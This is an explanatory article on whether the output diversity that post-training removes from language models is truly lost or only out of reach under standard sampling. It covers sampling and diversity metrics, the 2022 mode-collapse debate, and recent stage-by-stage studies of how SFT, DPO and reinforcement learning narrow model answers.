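# Is the Output Diversity That Training Suppresses in Language Models Lost or Only Out of Reach?

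## What would it mean for diversity to be lost rather than out of reach?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how probable each possible continuation is. Developers first train the model to predict text, and most then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. This further training tends to make its answers more alike. Someone who asks an assistant the same open-ended question many times will often get the same few answers, even when hundreds would be acceptable. The model may have lost the other answers, or it may still contain them but give them probabilities so low that they don't appear in ordinary use.

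In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at its default settings. The great majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without a history of earlier chats, and nearly all the answers came from a small set of cities. Each answer is valid on its own, so the repetition shows only across many requests. GPT-5.5 can write about a great many other cities when a user mentions them, so their names are not missing from the model, but this question may have no realistic chance of leading to them. It is harder to tell whether story plots, arguments or approaches to a proof are missing, because nobody has a full list of the valid ones to check against.

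### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds 100,000 tokens or more. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting the developer or user chooses. A sampling program (the decoder) draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 has a probability of 0.001.

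At a temperature of 1, the decoder uses the probabilities as the model computes them. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it. If one token is r times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99, 99 other acceptable tokens have 0.0001 each, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.0001. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the top token's lead over each acceptable alternative from 9,900 to 1 to about 100 to 1. It also raises the probability of each nonsensical token, and there are so many of them that together they account for about 61% of all draws. The top token accounts for 19%, and the 99 alternatives together account for another 19%. In real distributions, by contrast, acceptable and unacceptable tokens mix in the low ranks.

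Decoders commonly guard against the nonsensical tokens by truncation, which means discarding low-ranked tokens before the draw. Three rules are in wide use:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

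In the example above, at temperature 1, top-p sampling with p set to 0.95 and min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.05 both keep only the top token. Top-k sampling with k set to 50 keeps the top token and 49 of the 99 acceptable alternatives. Each rule gives the tokens it discards a probability of exactly zero for that draw, whatever probability the model gave them.

"Standard sampling" here means making one direct request per answer, with the default temperature and truncation settings. Most people use an assistant this way, and GPT-5.5 repeatedly mentions Valparaíso under these conditions.

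### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a forum post, it continues the post, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, usually in several stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with written answers. Preference training uses judgments of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check whether an answer is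 correct and rewards the model accordingly, which suits mathematics and programming.

Each stage changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities. An assistant has normally been through more than one stage, and companies often do not publish the details. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can therefore show that diversity fell, but not which stage caused it.

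### How researchers measure diversity

A measure of diversity needs a measure of quality alongside it, because a program that prints random letters hardly ever repeats itself. Validity is the share of a model's answers that are acceptable for the prompt. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compute diversity over the valid answers only. They take the model's probabilities for those answers, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when a single answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The exponential of H is the effective number of answers, so a model that divides its probability evenly among 50 valid answers has an effective number of 50. Dividing this number by the total number of valid answers gives a score of at most 1.

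Coverage is the share of all valid answers that turn up in a given number of attempts. Coverage and entropy can lead to very different conclusions about how diverse a model's output is. Suppose two imaginary models answer a question that has 1,000 valid answers. The even model gives each answer the same probability. The concentrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 999.

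| | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Different answers expected in 100 samples | 95 | 11 |
| Different answers expected in 10,000 samples | 1,000 | 633 |

The concentrated model has almost no diversity when measured by entropy, but a good deal when measured by coverage over 10,000 samples. Entropy alone does not distinguish rare answers from absent ones, because a model that gives one of three answers and practically never any other could also have an effective number of 2.8.

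Neither measure takes account of meaning. Two stories can have the same plot but hardly a sentence in common. To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Semantic diversity is usually the mean distance between the embeddings of several answers to one prompt. The Vendi score also uses pairwise comparisons. For n answers, researchers fill an n-by-n matrix with the similarity of each pair (1 for identical answers), divide it by n, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score is 1 when all the answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common, so it works as an effective number of answers that allows for partial similarity. Both measures depend on the choice of embedding or similarity function, and both describe only the answers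 that were sampled, not others the model could have given.

### Mode collapse: a post from 2022 and its correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is an early account of the effect by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. It compares OpenAI's davinci, presented as the base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply to "are bugs real?" every time, saying in effect that the question has no one answer. Many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger peak at 97. Across other prompts, the leading number generally had between 10% and 70% of the probability. janus called this mode collapse,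 after a familiar fault in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that can end up producing only a few types of output. The term now means any concentration of a model's answers on one or a few forms when many would be valid.

Readers suggested that the training had only lowered the effective temperature, in which case raising it again should undo the effect. When janus tried this, the answers to the question about bugs hardly changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they soon broke down into word salad, and stayed close to the template until then. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, makes the stronger claim that the temperature setting is useless after preference training because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. That cannot be literally true, since changing the temperature changes the ratio between any two unequal probabilities,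 but it fits what janus saw at moderate settings.

The post also contains an early version of the distinction between lost and hidden answers. In the worst case, janus wrote, training would scramble the reasonable tokens with the unreasonable ones, permanently losing the information needed to separate them. In the ranked lists, though, most of the tokens near the top were usually still reasonable, although their probabilities had shrunk to almost nothing. One prompt that imitated a Python session even restored the spread, leading text-davinci-002 to produce random numbers more evenly than davinci did. These observations suggest that the answers were hidden rather than lost, but they come from one person's inspection of a handful of prompts on one model.

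The post's original title, *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's later description, relayed in a comment on the update, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. Another commenter noted that earlier RLHF models might have written some of those highly rated outputs, in which case fine-tuning would have copied the collapse from them, but OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to check this.

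A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran similar prompts on text-davinci-003. The peak at 97 did not appear, and across four prompts the base model did not have consistently higher entropy. Commenters pointed out that both instruction-trained models descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong comparison. One of them also objected that entropy per token can stay high even when every story ends the same way, as with an earlier model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The commenter suggested that distances between embeddings might show this better. The reply was that OpenAI's embeddings had already been tried and had put large distances between completions that were clearly similar.

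After this exchange, little support remains for the causal claim. There is still a well-documented example of an instruction-trained model concentrating its output on a few answers, and evidence that supervised fine-tuning without RLHF can be enough to cause this.

### Lost relative to what?

In the simplest sense, an answer would be lost if the model gave it zero probability. Post-training can't do this, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because softmax takes the exponential of each token's score, and the exponential of any finite score is greater than zero. Every token therefore has some probability, and so does every possible answer.

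But a positive probability isn't enough to count as having the answer. A program that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce any given three-token city name with a probability of one in 10^15. It will produce any three-token string of nonsense just as often, so nobody would say it has a diverse repertoire of cities. A claim that diversity is "lost" can be tested only after the tester fixes the sampling budget (the number of attempts allowed before an answer counts as out of reach) and which changes to the decoder, the prompt or the weights are allowed.

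The effect of the budget follows from a short formula. If an answer has a probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it appears at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.0001, the answer appears in about 1% of runs of 100 samples and about 63% of runs of 10,000. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 samples. If training lowers p to 0.00000001, reaching 95% takes about 300 million samples, more than any ordinary study could draw. When p is the probability of a correct solution, the expression gives pass@k, a common measure for mathematics and programming problems.

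The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from a failed search. If 10,000 samples do not contain the answer, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.0003, but cannot tell whether p is one in ten thousand or one in a million, or whether the answer is gone.

When the decoder truncates, it can produce an answer only if it keeps every one of its tokens. If it discards even one, p becomes zero and no number of samples will produce that wording of the answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define sequence-level recall as the fraction of all valid answers that remain reachable when the decoder truncates at every step. An answer excluded this way is clearly out of reach rather than lost, because only the decoder excludes it and the model's own probability for it has not changed.

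With the budget stated, one can place an answer on a scale according to the smallest change that brings it out:

- **It appears under standard sampling.** No change is necessary.
- **It is reachable with another decoder.** The request and the weights stay as they are. The tester changes the temperature, the truncation rule or the way of drawing tokens.
- **It is reachable with another prompt.** The weights stay as they are. The tester rewords the request, adds examples, or asks for a long list instead of one answer.
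- **It is reachable only after light retraining.** The tester changes the weights, using little data and computation compared with the original training, and the data do not contain the answer.
- **It has to be taught anew.** The answer appears only after training on material that contains it.

An answer is lost if the model has to be taught it again. If another decoder, another prompt or light retraining is enough to recover the answer, it is still present in some form but out of reach under standard sampling. "Light" has no agreed threshold, so a study should state how much data and computation its retraining used.

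The scale ranks changes by how much they could contribute to the answer themselves. A temperature setting is a single number and cannot contain the name of a city, while a prompt can run to thousands of words and a training set can be far larger. Users may still find it easier to change the prompt than the temperature, because many consumer products allow any prompt but give no access to the decoder. One kind of change also can't always reproduce the effect of another. The Python prompt gave text-davinci-002 an even spread of numbers, which no temperature setting would have done while 97 remained the most likely number.

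A single answer has one place on the scale at a given budget, but diversity is a property of the whole set of valid answers. Of 1,000 cities, a model might produce 10 under standard sampling, 300 more with another decoder, and most of the rest when the prompt asks for a list. A claim that a model's diversity is intact or gone should include the share of valid answers it refers to.

The claim also needs a definition of recovery. A prompt that asks for 100 cities may well produce 100 cities, but it does not restore the probabilities that the base model gave to each city in reply to the original question, which some uses depend on. A researcher simulating survey answers, for instance, needs the right proportions as well as the right range of answers. janus made the related point about temperature that the sharpness of a distribution carries information of its own, and that reversing a change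 in sharpness requires some knowledge of what the probabilities ought to be.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long faced a similar problem with people and animals. They separate competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a long sentence still knows the grammar but has run short of working memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers, and illustrates it with two cases that had opposite outcomes.

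Infants expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys without appearing to care where they will land. Psychologists found this expectation by using a test that did not require infants to control their hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, and the infants looked measurably longer at the floating ones. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be only because their vocal tract is unsuited to English sounds. Researchers removed that obstacle by raising a chimpanzee, Nim, with human children and teaching him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone concludes that we can more safely say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

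If a change of decoder or prompt brings out a missing answer, the answer was only out of reach. If it stays missing after testers have removed every reasonable obstacle, the case for loss is stronger, but it depends on how wide a range of obstacles they thought to remove. One unsuccessful prompt is weak evidence of loss, and a failed systematic search over prompts, decoders and light retraining would be much better evidence, though still not proof.

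Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount language models' successes, and seldom ask whether a failure has a superficial cause. They describe three kinds of superficial cause, each of which may have a counterpart in the case of diversity.

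A task can include demands that have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf take their example from Hu and Frank, who tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Hu and Frank could prompt the model to choose the better English sentence or compare the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because it did not also require the model to produce a judgment about grammar. The same method works for missing answers. Instead of sampling until "Nairobi" appears, a tester who can read the probabilities can multiply those of its tokens after the prompt to get p, then use the formula above to find the number of samples required. The tester needs access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and must name the answer in advance, so the method helps less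 with a story that nobody has thought of.

A second cause is too little computation. Models that fail when they must answer at once often succeed when they first write out intermediate steps. A model asked to name one random city in a few tokens has little room to carry out anything like a random procedure, and it might have more in a longer answer.

The third cause is interference between mechanisms inside the network. In experiments on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), a network had formed a general method, but memorised input-output pairs still impaired its results on new problems until later training removed them. A strongly reinforced answer could similarly hide a broader distribution. The addition experiments do not show that this happens, and the comparison is useful mainly because it describes something researchers could look for inside a model.

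In the usual examples, competence means the capacity to get something right, and one success under good conditions is strong evidence of it. Diversity, however, is a pattern over many answers. If a model answers "Nairobi" when asked for the capital of Kenya, we learn that it can produce the name, but not whether it can spread its answers over the cities of the world.

Philosophers have also analysed ability as a conditional: to say that a person can swim is to say that she would swim if she tried. A version of this can apply to a language model even if it has no will. We can say that a model attempts a task when the task best explains its output, so that the output changes when the task changes but not when only irrelevant wording does. The model then has the ability to do the task if its attempts reliably succeed with some prompt and decoder. On this account, post-training may leave an ability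 in place but make the model attempt the task less often.

When GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso", it may be trying to pick a city at random and doing it badly, or it may be giving the best single example of a city that sounds random. Replacing "random" in the prompt with "little-known" or "picturesque" would help test this. If Valparaíso still dominated, the word "random" would explain little about the answer, and the repetition would be weak evidence about the model's ability to vary its answers when it tries to.

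The conditional analysis has a known weakness. Suppose post-training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt some kind of answer. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. The scale of reachability avoids this problem because an answer counts as reachable only if someone can actually make a change that brings it out.

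### When the test supplies the answer

An elicitation is any change of prompt, decoder or weights that aims to bring out what a model can do. It may also add what it appears to reveal. If a prompt lists 50 cities and the model then varies its answers among those 50, the variety came from the prompt. The same applies if someone retrains a model on a thousand varied stories and it then writes varied stories. Both results look like recovered diversity, but the model may have learned it from the prompt or the new training data.

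In practice, it is hard to tell whether diversity is lost or only out of reach. Other users had found that GPT-3 described the shapes of letters hopelessly badly, as nearly identical arrangements of rectangles and lines. janus got fairly accurate descriptions from text-davinci-002 with a prompt that contained several worked examples, each describing its letter in a different way. The examples may have released descriptions that were already available, or they may have taught the model how to compose them. Millière and Rathkopf defend the use of examples in a similar dispute, over a difficult grammar test. Human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while language models had received nothing. When Lampinen later put a few examples into the models' prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. Here the examples removed an unfair disadvantage. But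 that defence works because grammatical agreement has right answers, which a few examples cannot supply for new sentences. With open questions, an example of a valid answer already supplies part of what the test is meant to elicit.

The difficulty is greater with retraining, which changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Recovering diversity this way is indirect evidence about the earlier model. The evidence is stronger when the retraining was small, since a few hundred examples are unlikely to have taught the model thousands of new answers.

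Some checks can limit the problem. Testers can exclude from the count every answer that appears in the prompt or the training data, along with close paraphrases. They can also retrain the model on one subject and measure another. If training on varied recipes leads to varied city names, the recipes did not supply the cities, although the model may have learned a general habit of variation from them. A third check is to apply the same treatment to a weaker model. If both models gain equally, the treatment probably supplied much of the variety. A prompt that contains only a random string of characters is an easier case. It supplies randomness but no cities, so any valid city in the answer has to come from the model.

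## How much diversity does post-training remove, and how much of it was error?

Testers need to know how many answers are missing, and whether anyone would want them back, before searching for them. Base models give many answers that are wrong, off-topic or incoherent, and most measures of diversity count these as variety. If post-training removed only such answers, measured diversity could fall substantially without users losing anything useful.

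Researchers at first attributed the drop in diversity to preference training. In 2023, Kirk and Mediratta compared models after RLHF with models after SFT alone. The RLHF models' answers varied less in wording, topic and logical content, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token probabilities and on the variety of finished answers. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell stated the common view that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity and SFT does not. But comparing RLHF with SFT cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base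 model.

### Losses at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made the comparison from the base model onwards. They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies (checkpoints), each with about 7 billion weights:

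- **Base** has one checkpoint, the starting point for all the others.
- **Think** has three checkpoints, after SFT, DPO and RLVR. These models write a chain of thought, which is a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples for the SFT stage.
- **Instruct** has three checkpoints after the same three stages. These models answer directly. Their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
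- **RL-Zero** has six checkpoints, for which the institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

The 15 tasks range from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They deleted the chain of thought before measuring, so the results describe only the final answers. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

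| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think loses most of its diversity in SFT, while Instruct loses a substantial part later, in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly because little remained after SFT. The finished models keep only a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

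The SFT figure for Instruct reflects two changes, because the institute started this line from the Think checkpoint after SFT rather than from the base model. Diversity first fell by 62 points, then recovered by about 24 when training continued on broader data. A collapsed model can evidently become more varied again, but the model may have learned that variety from the 2.2 million new examples.

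The two lines went through the same methods in the same order but lost diversity at different stages, so the method alone does not predict the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, especially the number of models that wrote the example answers. Their comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the two sets of examples also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning, and one line descends from the other. All the checkpoints also belong to one model family at one size.

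RL-Zero keeps 93% of the base model's diversity but improves much less. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its variants get 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model judging the stories chose RL-Zero's over the base model's about half the time, and chose those of the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

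### Varied wording, similar meaning

The average distance between two answers to the same prompt falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among 16, falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, Think's Vendi score is 1.3.

Post-training often makes answers more varied in wording even as they become more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording by counting the different short runs of words across all 16 answers and adjusting for length. On the story-writing task, Think's wording score rises from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording may come from less repetition within each story, since such repetition also lowers the score and base models are prone to it. On GSM8K, however, the wording score falls from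 0.45 to 0.32.

A third measure uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think and Instruct both lose 78% of their semantic diversity. Think still scores 1.04, against 1.09 for the base model, while Instruct drops to 0.95. Think's answers have become much more alike in content and phrasing, but they still tend to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or an inconsistent model.

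### How much of the loss was error?

When a model stops making mistakes on a mathematics problem, its answers become more alike, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks whose answers a program can check, first over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. If training removed nothing but errors, diversity would fall over all the answers but stay the same over the correct ones.

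Suppose a base model gives four answers to a problem. Two are correct but use different methods, and the distance between them is 0.20. The other two are wrong, and every pair that includes a wrong answer has a distance of 0.44. Diversity, measured as the average distance between pairs, is 0.40 over all six pairs and 0.20 among the correct answers. After training, all four answers are correct and use nearly the same method, with a distance of 0.10 between any two, so both figures are 0.10. Diversity has fallen by 0.30 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers. A third of the overall drop is therefore lost diversity among correct answers, and the other two thirds came from removing errors.

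By the researchers' own account, 83.4% of the drop persists among correct answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about such things as format. The share is 57% to 64% on the three mathematics tasks and 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, it is less than 10%. However, the diversity scores in the paper's appendix lead to higher shares for the finished models on most of these tasks:

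| | Stated in the text | Think, from the scores | Instruct, from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4% | 95% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |

On MBPP, for example, Think's diversity falls from 0.291 to 0.089 over all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct ones, so the second drop is 65% of the first. For Instruct, 38% of the drop does not persist among correct answers, so the figure in the text may be the share due to errors, mislabeled. If the recalculated shares are right, errors account for less than half of the loss on five of the six tasks, all except HumanEval.

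Both sets of figures have limits. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it follows the instructions, even if it is dull, muddled or otherwise useless, so some of the variety lost among "correct" answers may have been poor material. The figure for correct answers also covers only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model succeeds on just 19% of its attempts at MBPP problems, probably the easier ones, so its correct answers come from a different mix of problems than those of the finished models.

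The contrast between the two programming tasks also appears when programs are compared by structure, ignoring variable names and similar details. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural distance falls from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval it falls only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and does not fall in Instruct.

This narrowing can reduce the benefit of repeated sampling. Majority voting, a common technique, draws many answers and takes the most frequent one. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with a version of Think on algebra problems, where both got about 49% right at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. But voting also works better when the wrong answers are scattered, so the diversity among correct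 answers may not have caused the larger gain.

### Suppressing the chain of thought

The Think models' answers might be alike because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the models answer immediately. If the reasoning was narrowing the answers, they should have become more varied without it.

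The finished Think model's semantic diversity changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks, while its accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that the collapse in diversity lies in the model's weights and not in the format of its replies.

The three summarisation tasks fit this conclusion less well, although the paper's text reports no recovery on any task. On TL;DR, a set of forum posts to summarise, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without the chain of thought, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it more than doubled from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with the base model's 0.279. Quality also fell. A judge model preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, below the base model's 26%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have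 come from bad summaries. A program cannot check summaries for correctness, so the researchers could not split this variety into good and bad answers as they did for the other six tasks.

### What the study did not try

In their abstract, Karouzos and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Inference time is when someone uses a finished model, so the claim covers every possible change of decoder or prompt. The only such change they made to the post-trained models was to remove the chain of thought.

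The researchers varied the temperature only for the base model. The study's settings reduced its semantic diversity by 11% on average compared with the settings its developers recommend, a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.7. This comparison resolves a reasonable worry about the base model's score, since the recommended settings would have made the gap to the finished models slightly larger. It doesn't show how Think or Instruct would behave at a higher temperature, and for that the researchers cite earlier work.

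The low temperature also further narrows the output of models that are already concentrated. At 0.6, a token 10 times less likely than the top one becomes about 46 times less likely, and top-p may then discard it. The researchers did not try other truncation rules, reworded prompts, worked examples or requests for several answers at once.

Like entropy, the experiments' main measure cannot distinguish a rare answer from an absent one. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and a completely different one otherwise, the average distance between its answers is close to zero, and drawing more samples would not raise it. The experiments establish a large loss of diversity under standard sampling and make it unlikely that the chain of thought is the main cause on most tasks. They do not show whether another decoder or prompt could recover the lost variety.

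### Content gathered into longer answers

Answers can also become more alike because each one covers more options. Suppose five replies from a base model each recommend a different way to manage time. If an assistant lists all five methods in every reply, its replies will hardly differ, but a user gets more variety from a single request.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this and the removal of unhelpful content account for much of the apparent loss of diversity. In the title, distributional pluralism means representing different views across many answers, and Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views in a single answer.

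Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, a model from Meta, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, where 1 means the same set of words. The average answer length rose from 37 words to 412.

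To find out what had disappeared, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the content of each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with material missing from the chat answer tended to be rated less helpful, and helpful base answers tended to overlap with the chat answer. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. Lake and colleagues found no sign that training had suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions.

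In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tested whether the chat model had gained anything that the base model lacked. They prompted the base model with three example questions and the chat model's answers to them, along with a summary of the chat model's answer to the new question. On the forum questions, the closest of five base answers had an average vocabulary overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. They take this as evidence that post-training selects behaviour the base model already has. However, the summary supplied much of the content, and the comparison is between the best of five base answers and an average pair of chat answers. The experiment also shows only that a base model can imitate an assistant, whereas the question of lost diversity is whether an assistant can still do what its base model did.

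The explanation fits questions that call for information or advice. Karouzos and colleagues measured only the distance between answers, so their results for such questions may include a shift from variety across answers to variety within each one. But the explanation cannot cover all their results, because the finished Olmo models also lost 63% of their semantic diversity on stories, and one story cannot combine five different plots. A long answer can also mention both sides of a dispute without developing either. GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness may favour the style of similar assistants. Lake and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion weights, on questions in English.

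### Counting only good answers

Someone who needs many usable answers cares less about how much the average pair differs than about how many good, different answers a fixed number of attempts will produce. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effective semantic diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They compared base, SFT and preference-trained models from the Llama and Tulu families on open-ended programming tasks and story prompts.

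The 108 programming prompts described only the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and left the model to decide what the program should do with it. The researchers sampled 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and produced an output. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differed. For stories, a judge model rated both quality and similarity.

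Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models were much less varied than SFT models by a measure of diversity that ignored quality, but more varied by effective semantic diversity, which takes quality into account. The difference in effective diversity was 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. All types of post-training also raised effective diversity above the base model's level. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-trained models' output was more repetitive than the SFT models', by 1.31 standard deviations. They produced more distinct programs in total because many more of their programs were valid.

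The score for stories shows how this can happen. Each pair's score is the difference between the two stories multiplied by the quality of each. Two stories with a difference of 0.6 and a quality of 0.5 each score 0.15. If training reduces the difference to 0.3 and raises the quality of each to 0.9, the score rises to 0.24, although the stories have become more alike. Quality also affects the pairwise score for programs, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model whose working programs all do the same thing can still score about 0.5 if half its programs fail.

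These results agree with those of Karouzos and colleagues more than the headline claims suggest. Both groups found less variety among valid or correct programs after further training, and both found large gains in quality. They disagree about which quantity to call diversity. A company that needs 1,000 different working programs may do better with the preference-trained model, but the comparison among valid answers is more relevant to whether post-training removed something the base model could do.

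The definition of "different" also helps explain why HumanEval looked like an exception. HumanEval specifies what each program must do, so all correct programs for the same problem should give the same outputs and would count as one program under Shypula and colleagues' definition. They can still differ in how they are written, but a short problem may leave little room for that. A small loss of diversity among correct answers on such a task is weak evidence that training preserves diversity on tasks that allow a wider range of answers.

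### Questions with no wrong answers

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used questions that people can legitimately answer differently and that allow only one choice per answer. If a model's answers to such questions become less diverse, neither removing errors nor combining content into longer answers can easily explain the change.

Their first test concerned associations between words and colours. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", twice for each word. One person's two choices tended to be closer together than choices by different people, which suggests that individuals have stable differences rather than all drawing at random from the same range. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each model and asked for colour codes for 199 words. They scored the gap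 between the variation within individuals and the variation across the group. No model reached the human score of 15.82.

In the second test, the models judged similarity, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. A statistical clustering method used these judgments to estimate the probability that the group held more than one version of a concept. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below these levels, and the few that reached them had not had the final round of preference training. The models also generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

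In both tests, the preference-trained model in each pair usually had less diversity than its counterpart, although one pair built on Google's Gemma was an exception at some temperatures. This result supports Kirk and Mediratta's earlier finding that preference training narrows answers beyond what SFT does. It does not measure all the diversity lost since the base model, because the only base model tested gave so many invalid answers that the researchers excluded it from the results, and the remaining counterparts had already gone through some post-training. A base model might have come closer to the human level, or it might also have fallen short.

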